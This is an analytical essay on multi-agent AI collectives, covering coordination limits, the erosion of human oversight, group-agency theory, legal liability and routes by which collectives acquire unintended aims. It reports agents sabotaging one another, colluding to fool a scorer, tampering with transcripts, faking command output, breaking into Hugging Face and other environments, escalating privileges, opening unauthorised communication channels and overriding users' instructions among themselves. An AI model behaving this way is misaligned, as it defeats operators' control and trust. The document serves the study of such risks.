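Financial analysis is easy to split up, since one agent can read the news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting in Minecraft, however, has to happen in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team with a controller assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and do the crafting, though only the last was necessary. With a fixed budget, every message between agents also leaves fewer tokens for thinking.

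Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. They also report that teams without communication multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a controller. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, and the rate of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

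The teams had at most four members, and the strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. A company that buys a collective also usually spends more than it would on one agent. The study is therefore a better guide to efficiency than to what a large, well-funded group can do. Costs rise with size, though. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when agents built web applications, token use per agent was lowest in groups of about eight and rose in larger groups.

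Anthropic's researchers saw coordination break down on a bigger scale when they had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the proposed code changes made it into the game. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did better mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared work and still had a high completion rate.

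Instances of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. That was harmless, but the same tendency can overwhelm a system with limited capacity. When agents had to share a queue for computing jobs and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117.

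Anthropic found something closer to groupthink in a different test, in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other models only 17 to 36 per cent, even though their members had all the facts between them.

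Members with conflicting instructions can sabotage one another. Anthropic started three instances of the same model and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without mentioning the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, killed competing processes and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out.

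In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest over which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. This was far better than sabotage, but the agents had decided among themselves whose instructions would count, and an operator who looked only at the working program might never have noticed.

### How checking gives way

Anyone who wants to stay in charge of a collective has to read at least some of what its members write. The July board held over 70,000 messages and files. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 583 hours, or more than fourteen 40-hour weeks. The Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages, which would take 22,500 hours to read at the same rate. To keep up during the 88-hour run, OpenAI would have needed about 256 people reading without a break. Those readers would still have missed most of the work,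 because the agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent.

Reading a random sample takes far less time, under six hours for one in a hundred items from the July board. But if ten of the 70,000 items revealed a plan, a sample of that size would miss all ten about 90 per cent of the time. Sampling can show what members usually do, but it is likely to miss the few messages that matter most. The company can have other agents read everything, as Wijk and colleagues did, but then it has to trust those agents.

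Suppose the grid company of the earlier example begins its trial by requiring an operator to approve every action. The collective submits 2,000 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, which adds up to about 67 hours of staff time. The operators catch five real mistakes a day, or one for every 13 hours of checking. Most of the actions are trivial, so the manager exempts the smallest ones, and nothing goes wrong. Then a better model halves the number of mistakes. Checking the remaining actions now seems even less worthwhile, so the manager lets most of them go ahead unless someone vetoes them. During a heatwave, the few approvals still required delay urgent switching, so the company suspends them until autumn, when nobody asks to have them back.

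Each of these decisions is reasonable given the figures the manager has, but those figures cover only ordinary mistakes made under normal conditions. When a collective makes fewer such mistakes, people have less reason to check it. Yet checking is also meant to catch the rare action that serves the collective's own aims, and a low rate of ordinary mistakes is only weak evidence that it won't take such an action.

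Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes that an agent should act only under a mandate, an explicit authorisation that someone can revoke. Without one, he warns, an agent that is always present can drift towards unbounded autonomy. His paper is theoretical and mainly concerns personal assistants, but it describes the grid manager's position well, because no one decided to put the collective in control. Ferreira also separates the power to withdraw a mandate from the power to switch an agent off, since a supplier may run a system that a customer has authorised. The grid company could end the collective's authority and still need its supplier to switch the collective off.

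Mathematicians have already begun to accept work that no person has read in full. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed its steps with several checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge admits that he does not fully understand the parts Claude worked out. Even so, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

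That confidence is reasonable, because software can check whether a proof follows from its premises. People only have to make sure that the statement at the top of the file is the right one. Software can check less for a grid operator. It can confirm that a switching plan keeps every line within its limits, but not that the collective chose the plan for the reasons its operators would want.

### Competition and what slows it

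OpenAI started its costly run on the prize problems because it had heard a rumour that two of them had been solved. It believed that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. In fact, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had solved a related problem. They had planned to spend more time on a readable write-up, which would have helped other people check the work, but they cut that step because they felt they had to publish early once word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

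Companies face the same temptation whenever review makes them slower than a competitor. If one freight firm lets a collective set prices and book lorries without approval, its rivals have to match its speed, find another advantage or lose customers. Anthropic expects some institutions to end up with no people in them, wherever agents are faster or cheaper. The forecast comes from a company that sells agents, though the article that makes it also warns about the consequences.

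*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a Gradient Institute report, described organisations as only starting to move from single agents to groups of agents. Adoption alone is a poor measure of how much control they have handed over, because that also depends on what the agents' tools can access.

Sceptics reply that companies will hold back because they have to pay for what goes wrong. A good test case is *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave single agents and teams 12 business tasks where profit or another commercial goal conflicted with ethics. The teams consistently did better on the commercial goal and worse on ethics. When a bank asked how to earn more from consumer loans, a single agent running Opus 4.1 declined to target the most profitable customers because it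 judged this to be predatory lending. A team of agents running the same model proposed seeking out borrowers in low-income areas and refinancing their loans automatically. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The gap was much smaller with the newer Opus 4.5.

A bank that followed the team's advice could face a large fine. Shen and colleagues point out that the lender Countrywide Financial was fined $335 million for a comparable strategy. But a fine comes long after the profits, and the team's proposal included a plan to reduce scrutiny from regulators. A manager comparing quarterly results would see the team outperforming a single agent and might well give the team more authority.

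People do sometimes put caution ahead of speed. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. A committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced that the argument is correct. But no customer is waiting for that proof, whereas a grid operator in a heatwave cannot take months to decide. Liability and regulation are likely to slow delegation most where harm is immediate and easy to trace to the company, and less where it builds up slowly or falls on people outside the firm.

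## When is a group of agents one agent with aims of its own?

When a company gives 500 agents control of its grid, they may simply cooperate, or they may form one larger agent. If they only cooperate, the company can learn a good deal about what to expect by testing the members. But a group that is itself an agent may choose a course of action that most of its members would reject if asked individually.

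### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied this question for human groups for more than two decades. In *Group Agency* (2011), they ask whether companies, churches and states are genuine agents or just collections of individuals that look unified from outside. List extends the account to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

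On this account, an agent meets at least three conditions. It has something that works like beliefs, which are internal states that represent how things are. It has something that works like goals, which are states that represent how it would like things to be. And it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. For example, a person goes to the kitchen because they want tea and believe there is some there.

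The grid collective could meet all three conditions. Its log records that a line is close to its limit, its instructions and monthly score favour a steady and cheap supply, and its agents can operate the switches. List thinks brains, computers and organisations can all support agency, and suggests that a company is already a kind of artificial intelligence, with people as its hardware. On this view, a collective of AI agents would be an organisation whose members run on computers.

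Many groups of agents are not themselves agents. The pedestrians on a street share no goal. Striking workers share a goal and coordinate, but List still regards the individual workers as the agents. He counts a group as an agent only if nobody can make sense of its behaviour otherwise. The members of a group agent don't have to agree, though. A company whose directors fight over its direction for years may still be an agent, as long as its overall behaviour makes sense only in terms of goals of its own.

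### Three agents and a power line

A group needs consistent judgements to act coherently, and these are surprisingly hard to get. Suppose three agents in the grid collective vote on whether to switch extra power onto a transmission line. All three agree that they should do so if the line is safe and demand is urgent, and not otherwise.

| | The line is safe | Demand is urgent | So switch now |
|---|---|---|---|
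| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent. Agent B, for example, sees no urgency and so votes against switching. But the majority votes that the line is safe, that demand is urgent and that the agents should not switch, which breaks the rule they all accepted.

Legal scholars first described this problem in courts with several judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives an example in which most judges find that a contract forbade an action, and most find that the defendant did it, yet most also find the defendant not liable. Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that needs a common position on several linked questions.

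A cleverer way of counting votes does not remove it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule for turning members' judgements into group judgements can always give a rational result and also meet these three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of views, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
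- Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.

A set of judgements is "rational" here if it is complete (for each statement, it accepts either the statement or its denial), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it includes whatever follows from it). The theorem applies to any group of two or more that has to judge at least two separate statements and their combination.

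The grid vote proves it for three agents. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's verdict on a statement depends only on how many agents support it. Three statements have exactly two supporters each: the line is safe, demand is urgent, and the agents should not switch. The rule must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the group to accept that the agents should switch. But that implies that the line is safe, which the group has rejected. Similar arguments work for groups of any size.

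Real groups do reach coherent decisions, so they must give something up. List and Pettit go through the options, and each option has a counterpart on the grid.

| What the group gives up | How the three agents then decide | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | They talk until their views line up | It depends on whether they converge |
| Anonymity | One agent, such as a controller, decides for all | The group follows that agent |
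| Systematicity | They vote on safety and urgency and derive the rest | They switch, although two of the three are against it |
| Completeness | They accept only what all three accept | They reach no decision |

Giving up completeness becomes a bigger problem as the number of linked questions grows. To guarantee consistency on *k* linked questions, a group has to require a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k*. With ten questions, that means more than 90 per cent, or at least 451 of 500 agents. List and Pettit expect most groups that work this way to get nothing done.

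Appointing a single decider avoids the paralysis, and later work suggests that such a decider is hard to avoid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that the result does not depend on treating all members or all questions alike. They required only that the group decide each question separately and adopt any answer that all members share. For sufficiently rich sets of questions, the only rules that met these demands and always gave rational results were dictatorships, in which one member's judgements always become the group's. Giving a controller the last word creates a dictatorship in this technical sense. It makes the collective coherent, but describing the controller's aims is then enough to describe the collective's.

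Voting on the premises can give a group a view that most of its members reject, or even one that none of them holds. List and Pettit imagine a company owned by its three employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has two votes in favour, so the company will make the sacrifice if it decides by voting on the premises.

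The group's view still comes entirely from its members. List and Pettit call this "holistic supervenience", according to a review of their 2011 book *Group Agency* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. The members' views on all the questions, taken together, fix the group's views on all of them. But the group's view on one question may not reflect the members' views on that question. If an operator asked each grid agent whether it would switch, two out of three would say "no", and the collective could still switch. Tests on single members are therefore a poor guide to what a group will decide.

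The theorem is of limited use for understanding AI collectives, because they seldom hold formal votes, and instances of one model may think so much alike that the dilemma rarely comes up. List and Pettit also note that majority voting always gives consistent answers if an odd number of members can be lined up in one order so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The group then adopts the views of the member in the middle.

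A group can also make a judgement without having an aim, because an aim has to last and a vote about one power line is over in a minute. List and Pettit's example of a political party is closer to an aim. The party promises tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June, and when it decides on the rest of the budget in September, those promises limit what it can consistently say. The same applies to a collective that reads its own log. Agents that join in September inherit commitments they had no part in making, and if they stick to them, the group has begun to steer its members.

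### Tests for aims of its own

A collective's behaviour is better evidence of its goals than a written statement of them, because it may not act on what is written. If members leave and the newcomers pursue the same goal, the goal probably lies in the group's records, rules and roles. If a member drifts away from the goal and the others bring it back into line, the group protects the goal. If members accept losses for the sake of the goal, their private interests don't fully explain what they do.

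| Group | Does the goal survive new members? | Does the group correct deviations? | Do members bear costs for the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A market | It has no common goal | Prices recover, because traders profit from it | No |
| An ant colony | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company | Usually | Yes | Partly, but it pays them |
| A thousand separate instances of one model | Only the model's habits recur | No | No |
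| The agents of July 2026 | Over several days | Sometimes | Some did |

The market shows why one test is not enough. If wheat is cheaper in one town than in the next, traders buy it in the first and sell it in the second until the gap closes. The traders only want a profit, though the result looks like correction. If their tastes or costs change, the market will settle just as readily on a different price.

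An ant colony passes every test. It outlives its workers, repairs its nest after damage and loses workers in its defence. No ant needs to understand the colony as a whole for this to happen, and the colony's goal came from evolution rather than agreement. A group can therefore have aims that none of its members understands. It is less clear whether a colony meets List's conditions in full, though a scent trail to food works somewhat like a shared belief, since it guides ants that have never seen the food.

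Companies mostly have to pay people for the kind of cooperation that ants give their colony for nothing. An employee who works late for a bonus is no worse off overall, so we can learn little about ordinary staff from the third test. But a company's goals clearly persist when its staff change, and auditors, managers and contracts keep people working toward them.

The thousand instances need a stricter version of the first test, in which we replace members with instances of a different model. Replacing one copy with another changes nothing because both are the same model, so it isn't evidence about the group. If instances of a different model take up the goal from the files and rules they find, the goal no longer depends on any particular set of weights.

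The evidence is mixed on whether the July agents were one agent with aims of its own. The goal of fooling the scorer passed from member to member, and the founder's successor also took over the false belief about the scorer. Agents on two different models worked on the project, which is some evidence that it was held together by more than the habits of a single model. However, the attack on Hugging Face slowed sharply after its coordinators' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues think the lack of useful findings there also contributed, so the attack may have slowed because the collective lost its coordinators or because it gave up on a method that had failed.

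Members corrected one another mainly about methods. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags too early, because they feared the scorer. When an agent asked whether it could use a new trick for faking the output of its own commands, the trick's developers told it to practise on something harmless first. This is how a group behaves when it looks after its prospects. But their rules for shared files worked less reliably.

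The members' sacrifices are the hardest part to interpret, since many of those that risked their runs thought they had little to lose. The attackers also had their own exercises to pass, much as every striker wants higher pay. Individual aims can therefore explain most of what the collective did, without a group agent. They explain less easily why an agent with a hopeless exercise spends its remaining budget on an experiment that only others can use, though Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". The July collective was probably a borderline case of a group agent, because it was better organised than a strike but far less durable than a company.

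Even a clear pass on all three tests would show only that a group has an aim. The grid collective could pass them while doing exactly what its company wants. To tell whether the aim is the group's own, we have to compare it with what the host asked for, which is easy in the July case.

### Objections to group aims

List argues that groups, and not only individuals, can have aims, because the best theories in social science explain some groups by giving them goals. Many people disagree, and take "Microsoft intends to raise its profits" as shorthand for what its managers and shareholders intend. But economists treat firms as profit-seekers, and political scientists have modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. If a theory needs a property to explain what we observe, List argues, we have provisional grounds to believe in that property, just as physicists believe in gravity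 and electromagnetic fields because their explanations need them. He adds that a firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human being does.

The argument depends on whether group goals are indispensable. A patient observer might explain a firm's behaviour through its employees, their contracts and its voting rules, without mentioning any goals of the firm itself. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with one based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. That kind of account explains most of the July events. It would be harder to apply to a collective that had replaced all its members several times and still pursued the same outcome, because no original members would be left whose intentions could explain it.

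Critics can also object that words like "ambition" are metaphors when people use them of software. They are right about "ambition", which suggests a desire for power or recognition that none of the tests can detect. "Aims of its own" is a much weaker claim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett famously argued that such language is justified if treating a thing as having beliefs and goals lets us predict a great deal of what it does. Physics predicts a volcano's behavior better than talk of goals does, but anyone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can anticipate many of its moves without knowing its code.

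List sets a stricter standard than Dennett. List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, but holds that agency itself consists in having the right internal states. The difference matters for language models, which can write fluently about goals whether or not they have any stable goal, so the July agents' talk of a "collective" proves little. A better test is to block one route to an outcome and see whether the group looks for another. On the board, some agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, others tried to tamper with the records of their work, and others targeted the grading process. An observer who assumed that the collective wanted to get past the scorer would have expected this kind of search and been less surprised when it extended to Hugging Face.

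A further objection, specific to AI, is that if all the members are copies of one model, there may be just one agent running in many places. But the copies have separate contexts and instructions, which can give them different beliefs and goals under List's conditions. In Anthropic's experiment, instances of a single model sabotaged one another, so they were plainly not acting as one agent. Even if the objection holds, a single agent with 500 bodies and strange aims would be no safer than a group of 500.

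The right way to count agents depends on the purpose. An engineer who finds a flaw in the weights should count models. An investigator has to count instances to find out which agent opened a switch. Someone who wants to predict the collective's next move should count separate sets of goals. The grid collective contains two models and 501 instances, including the controller, but it may be a single agent if they all work towards the same outcome.

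### Why the law has to count AIs

Courts will face this question whenever a collective causes harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. To decide who is liable, a court must first establish how many AIs were involved and which of them did what.

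Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action of an AI to a person or company, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity separates the AIs from one another as agents with stable goals of their own. They think the law will need thick identity because owners cannot supervise everything their agents do, so the law will sometimes have to deter the agents directly. A penalty deters only if it sets back the goals of the agent that misbehaved. A court that confiscates one instance's budget punishes the wrong target if the group that directed it carries on under other names.

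The grid vote shows how hard it can be to assign blame even with perfect records. Suppose the three agents vote on each premise, switch on the basis of the result, and overload the line. Agent C had warned that the line was unsafe, but the switch would not have gone ahead without its vote on urgency. Agent B also opposed switching but had wrongly judged the line safe. Only Agent A supported the decision, and its vote alone could not have carried the decision.

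The result can be a shortfall that List calls a responsibility gap. One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law held nobody adequately responsible. He argues that people are responsible for what a group or an AI system does if they knowingly carried out the action, authorised the system or designed it. On the grid, that would include the managers who approved the collective and the engineers who chose its voting rule. But their combined blame may be less than the harm seems to warrant.

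In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) proposes closing such gaps by holding some organisations responsible in their own right, and he defends civil and even criminal liability for companies. He limits this responsibility to group agents that can make moral judgements and act on them, have the information they need, and control their choices. In his later paper he proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets these conditions or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that moral AI is too much to demand, given the technical difficulties, and that there are other ways to check a system's quality.

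Strict liability looks more practical for something like a power grid. The owner or operator pays for any harm the system causes, even if nobody was careless. List discusses this as a fallback for systems that can't be responsible agents. A court would not need to settle whether the collective was one agent or 501, though it would still need thin identity to find the owner. But strict liability puts pressure only on the owner, so it has little effect on a collective the owner can no longer steer.

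Arbel and colleagues propose applying the law to the collective itself through an "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court, and each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to its owners. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with others that have the same goals, because a disloyal member could squander the company's money and computing power. A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt, so those that remained would tend to have coherent goals, and the law could influence them with fines.

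The proposal would make AIs easier to count by favouring groups that hold together around shared goals and own the means to pursue them, but nothing in that process ensures that those goals are the owners'. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp to obey the law even if none of its managers cares about the law, because paying damages would leave it with fewer resources. This works only if courts can detect the offence and collect the money, and if the penalty sets back the group's goals more than the offence advances them.

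## How could a collective come to pursue aims nobody gave it?

Nobody at OpenAI asked its agents to fool a scorer, and no electricity company would ask its grid collective to hide outages. A collective could still acquire such an aim in at least five ways: from a controller, through the division of work, from training, through persuasion among its members, or through habits that spread by copying. A vote can also commit a group to something most of its members reject, as the discursive dilemma shows, but AI collectives seldom vote.

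### A controller with the wrong aim

The simplest case needs only one misaligned agent. Suppose the grid controller has learned in training that only its monthly score matters, and the score includes only logged outages. It tells its 300 monitoring agents to log an outage only after five minutes, and gives a plausible reason, such as reducing false alarms. The agents follow the instruction without sharing the controller's aim or needing to know about it. They report back to the controller, so it also has a good deal of influence over what each learns about the others.

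One coordinator's priorities can direct the work of other agents, as happened when a new agent took over from the founder of the July message board. Some members had written "trip-wires", scripts that would post a message to the board when the scorer opened a member's flag file, after that member had stopped running. A few worked on 9 July, but then interest faded. According to Wijk and colleagues, the successor revived the idea, put a series of agents in charge of it and told them to recruit volunteers. Early on 11 July, a volunteer with technical help from about half a dozen others sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The successor was also unusually interested in tampering with transcripts, which accounted for over 15 per cent of its assignments, compared with a smaller share on the board as a whole.

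Members sometimes deferred to a coordinator without much argument. One member, considering an experiment that would probably ruin its own run, reasoned, "We should obey collective." But the members already wanted to get past the scorer, so the successor did not have to persuade them to adopt a new aim. The July case is good evidence that assignments affect what a group works on, but much weaker evidence that members would carry out a plan that served only the controller.

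*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025), a position paper, warns that ethical agents may become subservient to powerful, manipulative ones, but it does not test this experimentally. Shen and colleagues came closer to a test when they mixed agents that had ordinary instructions with agents told to ignore ethics. The more ordinary agents a team contained, the more ethical its proposals were and the worse they did commercially. However, the experiment varied the number of agents told to ignore ethics, not their rank. A direct test would put one misaligned controller over ordinary agents and measure how much of its aim they carry out.

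Even a successful test would not show where the controller got its aim. The aim would presumably come from training or bad instructions, as it would in a single agent. But in the collective, one faulty agent would direct the work of 500.

### Harmless pieces

A collective can also produce a harmful result that none of its agents, including the controller, intends. Suppose one grid agent ranks districts by the estimated cost of cutting off their power. Another notices that the meters in some villages report outages late, and records this as a data problem. A third cuts off the district with the lowest estimated cost whenever the grid has to shed load. The late meters make the villages' outages look shorter, which lowers their estimated cost, so the collective cuts off the same villages again and again even though each agent does its own job properly.

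Safety engineers have long studied failures of this kind. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply an established engineering method to AI. The method treats an accident as a failure to keep the whole system within its safe limits. They point out that control systems with several levels can create risk even when every component behaves as intended. However, their detailed analysis covers a simple control system, and they say it does not yet fully address systems with multiple agents.

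Shen and colleagues saw how this can happen with language models. In one task, agents built a news recommender to attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to get more views than true ones. A single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, in 30 of 50 runs, while a team used only a language model in 37 of 50, almost always without explicit safeguards. A project manager had split the team's work into tickets, and constraints left out of a ticket tended to be missing from the product.

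In the consulting tasks too, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that only searched the web or made financial projections did their part without raising any. An agent working alone saw the whole problem and always reasoned explicitly about the ethics.

But a missing safeguard does not by itself give a collective an aim of its own. The teams with the reckless recommenders were still trying to attract views, as the task required. For the division of work to give a collective its own aim, the group would have to maintain the unwanted result and restore it after a disturbance. The grid collective would meet that condition only if the company repaired the village meters and the agents then found another way to keep outages off the record.

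### Cooperation learned in training

OpenAI gives the fullest account of how unwanted cooperation can arise, based on a review of its training records after the July attack. The company uses an official tool to train its models to cooperate. The tool lets a model start a few subagents, hand out tasks and exchange information. The review found that, in rare cases, agents had set up their own communication channels when the tool was switched off.

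Collaboration between agents often began by accident. An agent left a note in some shared infrastructure, either to aid its own memory or to test how the system worked. Another agent found the note, inferred that others were present and realised that they could collaborate there. OpenAI gives a made-up example in which an agent hides a message in a web address, offering the answer to question 12 of a test and asking for the answer to question 19. Training then reinforced this collaboration, as it reinforces anything that tends to accompany a high score.

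OpenAI also measured how often this happened in one of the training runs that produced the main July model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. Serious cases can be such a small part of the total that a developer tracking only the total would have missed the increase.

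OpenAI also found that cheating increased over the training runs behind the July model, and that in one of them agents increasingly probed and exploited the systems around them. Two agents received rewards after exploiting such systems. One had to publish a post on a test social network with a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings and found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, which it used to give itself the same rights and change the time stamp. The other agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it broke into the environment that held the library and copied it.

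OpenAI believes the models began improvising channels by generalising from their training with the official tool, where cooperation helped. This is plausible, but the company reports no experiment that isolates the tool's effect. The models' growing general capability and the impossibility of some tasks may also have contributed. From May, the models could also find a working message board and may have learned from it. Training two copies of a model, one with the tool and one without, would help distinguish these explanations. The outside investigators could not settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover it.

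Whatever the cause, training rewarded a kind of cooperation that OpenAI had not authorised. The models acquired a tendency to look for other agents and pool resources with them. This tendency becomes a definite aim only once the agents have a use for the pooled resources, as they did in July with the impossible exercises.

### One member's idea

A group can also take up an aim because one member proposes it and the others agree. The search for a way into Hugging Face began as the founder's side project and was not a major priority for the successor. After two agents showed they could read files on Hugging Face's servers, another agent, MARB051, dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

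The members had seen that the method worked and could see others joining, so they had at least two reasons to join. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied the majority's influence by itself. They simulated groups of agents, typically 50, that all ran on the same model and each held one of two opinions. At every step, the researchers picked an agent at random, told it what the others thought and asked for its opinion. The agents kept no memory of earlier steps.

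For almost all the models and opinions tested, one formula fits the probability that an agent chooses opinion A:

P(*m*) = ½ [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the balance of opinion in the group, from +1 if everyone holds A to −1 if everyone holds B. The number *h* measures the model's own bias towards A, and *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority.

In a model with *β* = 2 and a mild bias towards A of *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A about 60 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group holds B, the agent chooses A only about 6 per cent of the time. That is less than A's 10 per cent share, so A's share shrinks until about 96 per cent of the group holds B. With a stronger bias of *h* = 0.3, an agent in the same group chooses A about 12 per cent of the time, so A's share grows and the group eventually returns to A, the opinion its members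 favour.

A majority that goes against the model's bias can last a long time if *β* is greater than 1 and the bias *h* is less than *s* − artanh(*s*)/*β*, where *s* = √(1 − 1/*β*). For *β* = 2 this limit is about 0.27, which is why the two examples end differently.

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. The wrong majority could last on over 60 per cent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B and on 30 per cent with ChatGPT. Some preferences were too strong to dislodge. Groups running Gemma, for example, always came back to renewable energy over fossil fuels. On another question, the researchers took a group of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their opinion. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 had left. De Marzo and colleagues write of small numbers of adversarial agents, but 35 is large relative to a group of 50.

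These agents only stated an opinion after seeing a tally; they did not argue, plan or act. "Misaligned" meant only that the group ended up on the opposite side from the one it reached when it started evenly split. Members of a real collective can check whether a proposal works, as the July agents did. Conformity may therefore help explain how quickly a project spreads, but it is a poor explanation of why anyone starts one.

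### Habits that get copied

Copying can shape a collective even when nobody tries to persuade anyone. If members imitate what they find in the shared files, the habits that are easiest to find and reuse will become common, whether or not they serve the host. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites research in which populations of language-model agents developed shared conventions and collective biases without central direction.

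Several practices spread from agent to agent on the July board. One agent inspected another's personal inbox about seven minutes after it appeared and copied the format for its own inbox, which eventually held 124 entries. Tools for faking the output of commands also spread, and Wijk and colleagues found signs of their use in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they had. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages.

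Copying also preserves mistakes, unless something exposes them. The July agents dropped a wrong theory about the restarts when they saw counterexamples, but no agent's experience could correct their false belief about the scorer. In a collective that ran for years, beliefs that nobody can test might pile up in the log, and every new member would read them as facts.

Training is a slower form of selection, but its results last longer because rewarded habits are stored in the model's weights. Deleting the text on a message board, which anyone with access can do, doesn't remove them. After OpenAI erased the first message board, agents soon started another. They were running on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use, and OpenAI thinks the habits reinforced in training probably made the idea more obvious to them.

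Most of this can be explained more simply as learning from others. The inboxes, signatures and faking tools were useful to the agents that copied them, and the agents often wrote down why they were adopting them. To show that selection can create aims by itself, researchers would have to find a habit that spread although it served none of the members' purposes. The false belief about the scorer comes closest, since it wasted days of the agents' work, but the published paper gave them a reason to believe it. Hosts can also use selection to their advantage by promptly removing dishonest log entries, so that new members mostly find honest ones to copy.

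### Are agents that are safe alone also safe together?

These routes matter more because well-behaved agents can't be relied on to behave well as a group. When Shen and colleagues compared single agents with teams, they graded the consulting proposals against the constitution that Anthropic publishes and trains its Claude models to follow. On a scale from 1 to 7, single agents running Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than teams did.

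Part of that difference arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who assessed 74 of the proposals also scored single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams. How a team was organised mattered little across 90 different teams of 3 to 16 agents.

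The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two of the three types of task.

| Type of task | Teams' ethics shortfall with Opus 4.1 (scale 0 to 1) | Shortfall with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
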